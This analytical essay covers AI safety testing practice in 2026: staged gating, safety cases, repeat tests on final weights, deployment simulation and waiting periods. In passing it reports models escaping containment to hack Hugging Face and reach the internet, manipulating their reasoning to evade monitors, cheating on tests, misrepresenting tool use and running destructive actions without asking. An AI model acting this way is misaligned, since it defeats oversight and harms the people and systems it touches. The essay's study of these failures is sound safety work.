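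Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, accepted tighter limits for its six-week pilot. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They take no payment from OpenAI. But under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which Apollo had argued were the models that outsiders most needed to be on site to test. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, while the public will get only those about models that OpenAI has already released.

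## OpenAI's staged checks in 2026: testing before each step

Outside evaluators want to work inside OpenAI partly because a model can do damage long before launch. METR made this argument in January 2025, when most safety policies focused on tests before public release. It compared those tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm the public before it has any customers if someone steals it, staff misuse it, or it pursues unintended goals.

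A developer can withdraw a model from public use or stop its staff from using it, but the weights can still be stolen after training stops. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before training more powerful models, and to avoid developing models their safeguards could not handle. A test of the finished model comes too late for either purpose, although METR still considered such tests necessary.

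*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced models internally first and might never release some of them. It recommended testing for scheming before internal use and limiting which staff could use a model. Internal use has since become heavy at OpenAI, where by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

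The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how a safety test can cause harm before it is finished. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk.

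OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But testers often need a version with fewer restrictions, so a dangerous capability test can be one of the riskier things a developer does with a model. It is safer to start with tests that give the model very little access to other systems. The developer can use the results to judge how much isolation it needs before running more realistic tests with tools and networks.

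### Astra's early warning

OpenAI was still strengthening its research systems when tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, changed its plans. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this finding on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests.

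A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Without waiting to confirm that Astra could do either, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter security requirements. It also improved the protection of the weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

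OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also isolated its research systems more strongly from the internet and from each other. A significant number of Astra jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to the more secure systems. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

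| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports the two-week pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| By 6 September | OpenAI begins releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |
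| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet during training, which leads to a second pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The second pause ends |

The early tests of Astra caused only part of this delay. OpenAI introduced the two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, and cited both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. The Astra results led directly to the stricter controls on that model. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hasn't published the original launch date, so the length of the launch delay is unknown.

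The warning came no more than 30 days before release began. During the summer, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this training may have preceded the warning. But if OpenAI had first discovered the danger after freezing the weights, any further refusal training would have meant changing them again. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at launch.

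### How staged gating works

Staged gating makes it practical to look for such dangers throughout training. The developer frequently runs automated tests that take few resources, and uses more resource-intensive expert tests only when an automated result reaches a threshold it set in advance. It also requires a review before the model moves to a riskier stage of use.

The developer first has to decide how often to run the cheap tests. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary from the time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, which can produce a more capable model with the same hardware. Under this rule, an eightfold increase in effective compute during a run would require tests at three successive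 doublings. The framework also called for training the model further in dangerous abilities before the tests, to find out what a determined user might get from it.

When a checkpoint reaches the trigger, specialists investigate whether the automated result reflects a real danger. OpenAI needed both automated tests and expert investigation for Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on a set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that some answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 recent, serious flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and produced working attacks, which was much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on tasks it might have seen before.

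The developer then decides what the model may be used for next. According to its November account, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each stage calls for different evidence. During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model, and it runs frontier training without live internet access. Before and during internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Release adds the problem of misuse by a very large number of people.

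OpenAI's monitoring follows the same principle. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more. The most serious alerts go to staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A developer could sensibly apply this rule to dangerous capability tests too, so that an unresolved warning stops the model from moving to the next stage.

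Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have similar triggers, called "alert thresholds". The 2025 version of its framework, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, requires a response plan when a model reaches one. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. In both cases, people inside the company make the main decision.

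A developer whose models are well behind the frontier can use a simpler version. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, starts with low-cost tests and a threshold for general capability, then adds more demanding measures as the models approach dangerous levels. A small company therefore doesn't have to pay for a laboratory trial of a model that struggles with basic biology questions.

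### What a cheap test saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer saves 50 checkpoints during training, and 5 of them are dangerous. A cheap test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 45. The expected number of flagged checkpoints is

0.9 × 5 + 0.2 × 45 = 4.5 + 9 = 13.5.

If every flagged checkpoint gets a costly test, the developer runs an average of 13.5 costly tests instead of 50, but misses an average of 0.5 dangerous checkpoints. Two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, which is to be expected when dangerous checkpoints are rare and the developer wants to catch most of them.

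The developer can lower the score that triggers a costly test. The table shows how this might change the results, assuming the costly test is always right.

| Trigger | Dangerous checkpoints flagged | Other checkpoints flagged | Costly tests | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | 98% | 40% | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| Test everything | 100% | 100% | 50 | 0 |

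Going from the medium trigger to the low one adds 9.4 costly tests and catches 0.4 more dangerous checkpoints, or about 24 tests for each extra one caught. Testing every checkpoint adds another 27.1 tests and catches the remaining 0.1, or 271 tests for each extra one caught. The low trigger may well be worth the extra tests if a missed danger could kill many people. Testing every checkpoint is much harder to justify, and the same experts could probably do more good by looking for dangers that the cheap test doesn't cover.

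Developers also have a reason to set the trigger lower than their own results seem to require. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no group of testers can draw out everything that internet users will get from a model after release. A model that scores just below the danger level in testing may therefore have an ability above it.

Even the medium trigger takes too long if each intensive test is a 21-day red-team exercise, because one team would need 284 days to run 13.5 of them. Developers are therefore likely to test one checkpoint thoroughly and apply the result to its neighbours, so they again have to decide how similar two checkpoints are.

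The average of 0.5 missed checkpoints is also misleading because the checkpoints are similar. If the cheap test misses one dangerous checkpoint because its tasks don't cover the relevant ability, it will probably miss the next one for the same reason. If errors were independent, the chance of missing all five dangerous checkpoints would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the test either catches all five or misses all five, that chance is 1 in 10, even though the average number missed is still 0.5.

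One correct warning is usually enough to make a developer examine the whole run. A developer that tests five checkpoints would almost certainly get that warning if the test's errors were independent, but if the errors cluster, repeating the test may be little better than running it once. Adding a different kind of test would help more. Having experts occasionally examine a checkpoint that raised no alarm would also help, because otherwise the developer can't learn what the test misses.

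Abilities generally grow during training, so the five dangerous checkpoints would probably be the last five, and many of the false alarms would come just before them. Those false alarms would still be useful, because they would give the developer time to prepare safeguards.

The savings disappear when the cheap test becomes too easy. If every checkpoint gets a perfect score, as Astra did on the public exploit tasks, the developer has to send all 50 to the experts or find a harder test. Most of Anthropic's automated biology tests were already too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers therefore need new cheap tests ready before the old ones stop distinguishing between models.

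### Safety cases and the second pause

Test results alone can't show that it is safe to continue training, because that also depends, for example, on whether the model can reach the internet and how quickly staff would notice if it did. A safety case sets out the argument that continuing is safe, with evidence for each part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, where companies use it to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment, so even before it had a product to release, a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

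On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It was practising research questions with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case had assumed the model could not get out, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

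The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring worked. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. A drill might have revealed this fault with little effort, since testing a shutdown system doesn't require a dangerous model.

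OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, which also delayed safety tests. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more adversarial testing. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to need further pauses as AI developed.

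Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

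The September safety case did not keep the model offline, but it made the failure easier to diagnose because OpenAI could identify the assumption that had failed and check whether other runs depended on it. This is an advantage over a general statement that training is safe. But a safety case can also give false confidence if the first test of its assumptions is a model's own behavior.

By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have prevented most of the two and a half hours of extra running time in September. It would not have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert or the time staff needed to decide what to do. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that models such as Astra can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex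 tasks without it, as Kahn reports. A safety case that depends on reading this reasoning could therefore fail for the next model even if the monitoring system stays the same.

### Who sets the trigger

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it, and then decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It announced the last two decisions on the same day and began the release within days. A mandatory waiting period would have given outsiders time to question those decisions.

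OpenAI was also revising the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. There were good reasons to update it, but if the company that must follow a trigger can also rewrite it, outsiders need to know whether a change reflects better evidence or a wish to avoid another delay.

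Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Developers have no shared trigger for pausing, so it is difficult to tell whether Anthropic's models were safer or the company judged similar behaviour differently. The claim deserved some scepticism because, according to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

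Formal commitments can also be weaker at the early stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages risks covered by Californian and European law. It applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around human oversight. A thief or a careless employee could still do great harm with a model that falls outside those cases.

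OpenAI made substantial sacrifices when its own tests found warning signs, which is some evidence that a voluntary trigger can work. Pachocki nevertheless wants the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had followed its own rules, but someone would still need the power to stop training if it had not.

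### Dangers that appear between checks

A capability may also emerge too quickly for the testing schedule. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that one important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risk could therefore change over a threefold increase or less. A fivefold increase contains about 2.3 doublings, so OpenAI's original schedule of testing at every doubling would provide at least two tests, while testing only at every fourfold increase might provide just one.

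Frequent tests reduce this problem, but scheduling them by compute is imperfect. A short period of post-training adds little to total compute but can teach a model to use a new tool or persist much longer at a task. Better agent software can have a similar effect without changing the weights. After these changes too, developers should run the tests that need few resources.

Tests may also miss dangers that appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff encountered new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. If it had released the model based on the earlier results, customers might have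 encountered the failures first.

This is a good reason to limit internal use at first, monitor it closely, and make it easy to stop. It also means staff use is partly a test, and a risky one. A developer that releases the model widely inside the company as soon as it passes the automated tests loses much of the benefit of a separate internal stage.

An earlier pass can also become out of date when training continues. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference and less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI could not rely on GPT-6 Astra's approval to show that its successor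 was safe to release, because the persistence that made the new version more useful had also changed its risks.

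## Short repeat tests on the final weights

Further training can change a model between a slow test and the freeze, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. The easiest way to check for this is a confirmatory re-run, in which the developer repeats a few earlier tests on the final weights and compares the scores. If the scores match, the developer has some reason to believe that the results of its slower tests, such as expert red-teaming, still apply to the model it is about to release. In the earlier example, the developer had seven days between the freeze and the decision, which is enough for a repeat lasting two or three days.

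### What developers report

Finding out which version a developer tested is easier than finding out how much the scores changed. The Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025 that Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), xAI (Grok 4) and the Chinese company Z.ai (GLM-4.6) had run their final round of safety tests on the version they released. Testing the released version is of limited value if the developer runs few tests. For Z.ai, the institute found no mention of tests for cyberattacks, AI research or scheming.

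xAI tested Grok 4 Fast only on the near-final checkpoint and reported no repeat on the final weights. It had some room for error, because it judged the model slightly less capable than Grok 4. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was giving results for the "final deployed checkpoint" unless it stated otherwise. The outside testers, who looked for scheming and for weak refusals, had only an early version. xAI published no comparison of the two.

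SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its question sets only on the later one. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning both checkpoints by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after SecureBio's access ended, says that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model". SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model and report any differences as needed.

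Later figures suggest that one difference may not have been slight. World-Class Bio has 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. The April checkpoint scored 53.2 per cent on it, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 as 59.7 per cent. The checkpoint refused 4.9 per cent of the time, but leaving out the refusals would raise its score to about 56 per cent at most. The rest of the gap could come from the last changes in training or from different test settings. If the model did improve by several points after the outside test, a re-run should detect the change.

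SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. For simplicity, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results only for the "representative launch candidate" and a version of it without refusals. This fits the rule SecureBio has since published, which is to test versions as close to deployment as possible. Scores for the earlier checkpoints would also have been useful, because they would have shown how much a model changes in its last weeks of development.

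Some developers skip the repeat when they consider the last changes minor. *Scope of testing*, a page from OpenAI's system card for o1, describes how the company carried over results from a near-final checkpoint to the final model in December 2024. The later training had made what OpenAI called incremental improvements to how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. Anthropic did more for Claude Mythos Preview, using automated scores to link its human tests of an earlier checkpoint to the released model.

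### Choosing the tests

Most tests in a short set have to be automated, because the developer has only a few days and must test both versions under the same conditions. The developer should favour automated tests whose results could still change a decision. OpenAI's biology tests for the GPT-5.6 models are an example. The table gives the best score among the three models and the score at which OpenAI would treat the result as a sign of each danger level.

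| Test | Best score | Threshold | Danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% | High |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 84.1% | 80% | High |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% | High |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 43.5% | 54% | High |
| Predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.600 | Critical |

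OpenAI already treated the models as High, so repeating the first four tests could not have changed their classification. The last test is a much better one to repeat, because the score was fairly close to the threshold for a more severe level and software can grade the model's 1,000 predictions quickly.

The developer should also ask what the last weeks of training were meant to improve. Late reinforcement learning often makes a model more persistent, which matters most in long tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributed the rise to persistence. A quiz on hacking terms might not have revealed this change. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.5 further to produce a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It ran new biology tests on that model but carried over its assessment of AI self-improvement. That is reasonable if the extra training affected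 only biology, and a small random sample of tasks from the other tests would help check this assumption.

Refusals can distort the comparison. On the 60 questions about practical knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent if refusals counted as failures and 83.8 per cent if they counted as successes. So if late training makes a model refuse more often, its score can drop even though its knowledge hasn't changed. In an extreme case, SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA order screening. The launch candidate refused outright, while the version without refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. A re-run for dangerous abilities therefore needs a helpful-only version of the final weights. The developer may have to make one after the freeze, which takes some of the available time.

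### How many tasks it takes

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so two runs of the same model rarely produce the same score. If the model succeeds at a share *p* of *n* tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a 95 per cent margin of about

1.96 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

With 100 tasks per test and scores near 40 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two scores is 1.96 × √(0.48 / 100) = 0.136, or about 14 points either way, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent could easily be chance.

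Many real suites are smaller. Grok 4 Fast solved 30 per cent of CyBench, a public suite of 40 hacking challenges. By the same formula, a re-run on the final weights could have scored anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent without clearly showing a change. On its hardest short hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute scored GPT-5.5 at 90.5 per cent, with a margin of 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 at 71.4 per cent, with a margin of 19.8. These figures match 19 and 15 successes on 21 tasks. The tasks barely separate two successive models, so they are unlikely to detect the effect of one more week of training.

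To find the number of attempts needed, a developer can use the formula from the Active Site trial. The factor is 6.2 instead of 8.6 if the developer accepts an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For a rise from 40 to 45 per cent,

*n* = 6.2 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,200 attempts per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number a great deal. A task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so most outcomes stay the same and only the changes matter. If *c* is the share of tasks whose outcome changes and *d* is the rise in the score, the developer needs about

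*n* = 6.2 × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

tasks. Suppose the final version solves 10 per cent of the tasks that the earlier one failed, as a share of the whole set, and fails 5 per cent that the earlier one solved. Then *c* is 0.15, *d* is 0.05, and *n* is about 365. The table extends the example to other rises, always assuming that the final version newly fails 5 per cent of the tasks.

| Rise in score | Attempts per version, independent runs | Tasks, if both versions face the same ones |
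|---|---|---|
| 40% to 42% | 7,500 | 1,850 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,200 | 365 |
| 40% to 50% | 300 | 120 |
| 40% to 60% | 75 | 40 |

A short re-run can detect a large jump in capability with a few dozen tasks, but it needs far more to detect a small change. The need for many tasks favours quiz questions, which are easy to run by the thousand, over long agent tasks, even though agent tasks are often closer to the real danger.

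A developer with too few tasks can run each one several times. SecureBio ran its 322 virology questions at least ten times each and reported a score of 52.0 per cent, give or take 0.3 points. That margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it presumably covers only the variation between runs. It is suitable for judging whether two versions differ on these 322 questions, but too narrow for a claim about virology in general, because a different set of questions might have moved the score by several points.

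### Equivalence and the margin

Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 40 per cent on 100 tasks and the final version scores 43 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show the two versions are equally capable, because the data are also compatible with a rise of about 14 points. Smaller tests can miss larger changes, so a developer could get a reassuring result simply by running fewer tasks.

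OpenAI reasoned similarly when it wrote that GPT-5.5 performed "on par" with GPT-5.4 in difficult tests of disallowed content, and that most of the declines were not statistically significant. In the extremism category, the share of acceptable answers fell from 100 to 92.5 per cent. OpenAI was comparing successive models, but the same reasoning would be just as weak in a re-run on the final weights.

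An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the re-run, the developer sets a margin, the largest rise it is prepared to accept. It then calculates an upper limit on the real rise, usually with 95 per cent confidence, and treats the earlier results as still valid only if this limit is below the margin. (Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test, since a fall in a dangerous ability is no cause for concern.)

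With a margin of 5 points, the 100-task example fails, because its upper limit is about 14 points. Suppose instead that both versions attempt the same 365 tasks. The final version solves 30 that the earlier one failed, and fails 25 that the earlier one solved. The net rise is 5 tasks, or 1.4 points, and the upper limit is about 4.7 points, so this re-run passes. A noisy test is now more likely to fail, which gives the developer a reason to run enough tasks. If the model's ability hasn't changed but 15 per cent of outcomes still differ, the developer needs about 370 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

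The margin should depend on how close the model's score is to the level at which the developer would act. A developer that acts at 45 per cent and has measured 40 can't sensibly accept a rise of 10 points. Even a 5-point margin would be generous, since the measurement of 40 is uncertain. For one biochemistry test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI decided in advance that a 30-point rise from GPT-5.4 would warrant further investigation. The score rose 1.35 points, from 30.97 to 32.32 per cent. Setting the limit beforehand is good practice, but the score would have had to almost double to reach it. Developers should allow a much smaller rise over the last week of training.

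Adding more tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer repeats ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Staff who expect false alarms may explain away a real warning. The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which one or two tests are the main ones and what it will do if any of the others gives a surprising result.

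### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way for OpenAI to test a candidate model on what its users actually ask. OpenAI took conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then graded the new answers for misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad answers is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI can then check the forecast by grading real conversations with the released model in the same way.

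The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

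When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84 per cent of cases. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

The simulation did less well when compared with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 types, and its average accuracy was no better than the simple forecast's. This comparison matters for repeat tests because a developer that carries over old results is also assuming that nothing has changed. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had stayed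 much the same. A repeat test is most valuable when the model has changed, but the developer usually doesn't know beforehand whether it has.

The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI may therefore be able to fix much of the problem, but a developer relying on the forecast at the time would have greatly underestimated how often the model did this.

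A simulation is also harder for a model to recognise as a test than a conventional test is. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test, it flagged at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. This is an advantage over the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo could not interpret.

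Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model, which has access to a copy of the code and the original session, to imitate the tools' responses. In a study of about 120,000 internal coding sessions, another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair and chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance.

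OpenAI used both kinds of simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol. For ordinary chats, it forecast that sexual content violating its rules would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers, and judged that this increase did not materially change the model's risk. For internal coding, it forecast more actions that a user would strongly object to, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

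A deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not how dangerous its capabilities are. Few users ask for help with a pathogen, and a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. A model could become twice as good at writing cyberattacks without changing the simulated rate of misbehaviour. The simulation can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. OpenAI can therefore use the simulation to supplement a re-run of capability tests, but not to replace it.

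### What a re-run is worth

The main argument for a confirmatory re-run is that it takes little time or work. The tasks, software and earlier scores already exist, and the computers can run many tasks at once. A few hundred well-chosen tasks should reveal whether a bug has damaged the final version or late training has made the model much better at long tasks. I expect most re-runs to find nothing important, but a model that millions of people will use justifies a few days of automated testing.

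A short re-run of automated tests cannot repeat an uplift study. It can support the old result only indirectly, and only if the automated scores reflect what the study measured. Two versions could score the same on a virology quiz while one was much better at explaining to a beginner why their cells had died. The developer could partly check for this by having a few of the original experts spend a day with the final version. A day would be too short for a new assessment, but the experts might notice a change that no quiz covers.

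The short set also misses any ability that nobody thought to include. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so developers had no reason to look for it in earlier test suites. And testing the final weights doesn't give a reliable result if the model has learned to cheat on the test, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers must also have the right version of the safeguards. The UK institute took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. Before a repeat test starts, someone needs to confirm that the weights and filters are the ones the public will get.

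Most importantly, repeat tests must happen early enough for a bad result to stop the launch. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests of GPT-5.5 after deployment, when OpenAI could tighten filters or withdraw the model but could no longer prevent the first misuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the biology safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a small group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent. Finding this during a limited release is much better than finding it after a general one. A repeat test after release is too late if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

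Even a re-run before launch leaves little time to respond. If the test takes two days and correcting the fault takes three, then the test, the correction and a repeat test use up all seven days in the earlier example, and a second failure would delay the launch. The people deciding whether to launch will be under pressure to find a reason to dismiss a bad result. A developer can guard against this by publishing the margin before the re-run and committing not to launch until a model meets it.

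Weights can also change after release. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, assessed them again, and kept the same risk levels and safeguards. A company that updates its models every month or two can't run a new laboratory trial for each update, but it can repeat a few hundred automated tasks. It should compare each new version with both the previous one and the one that went through the slow tests. If it checks only against the previous one, five updates that each add 4 points would all pass a limit of 5 points per update, even though the final model would be 20 points above the version that the experts examined.

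## Fixed testing periods: from 20 business days to 90 days

A confirmatory re-run has to fit into whatever days the launch schedule leaves. With a fixed testing period, a government or the company reserves a minimum number of days for testing, so if training runs late, the launch is delayed and testing isn't cut short. Proposals for fixed waits range from 10 days to nine months. It also matters a great deal what starts the period and what the developer has to hold back until it ends.

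### Twenty business days

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as the minimum that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods" (Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen). AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls 20 business days "often necessary" to complete every stage of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel".

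Neither line mentions the freeze. Under this wording, a developer could test a checkpoint for all 20 days while training continued, then release a model that had changed. The wording is also fairly soft, since "appropriate" and "often necessary" describe good practice and don't forbid a launch before the 20 days are over.

Twenty business days are four weeks if there are no holidays. Outside testers have rarely had that long. Even METR's access to GPT-5, apparently the longest for any recent model on miclchen's list, began four weeks before release. Two months after the EU published its code, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the recommended period. These cases don't show that anyone broke the code, because the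 developers' own staff may have tested for longer and the quoted line does not reserve the time for outsiders.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer waiting period with a different purpose, to limit how fast AI improves itself. It is one of five elements of a federal law outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and control over the pace of frontier development. During the waiting period, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström,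 2026).

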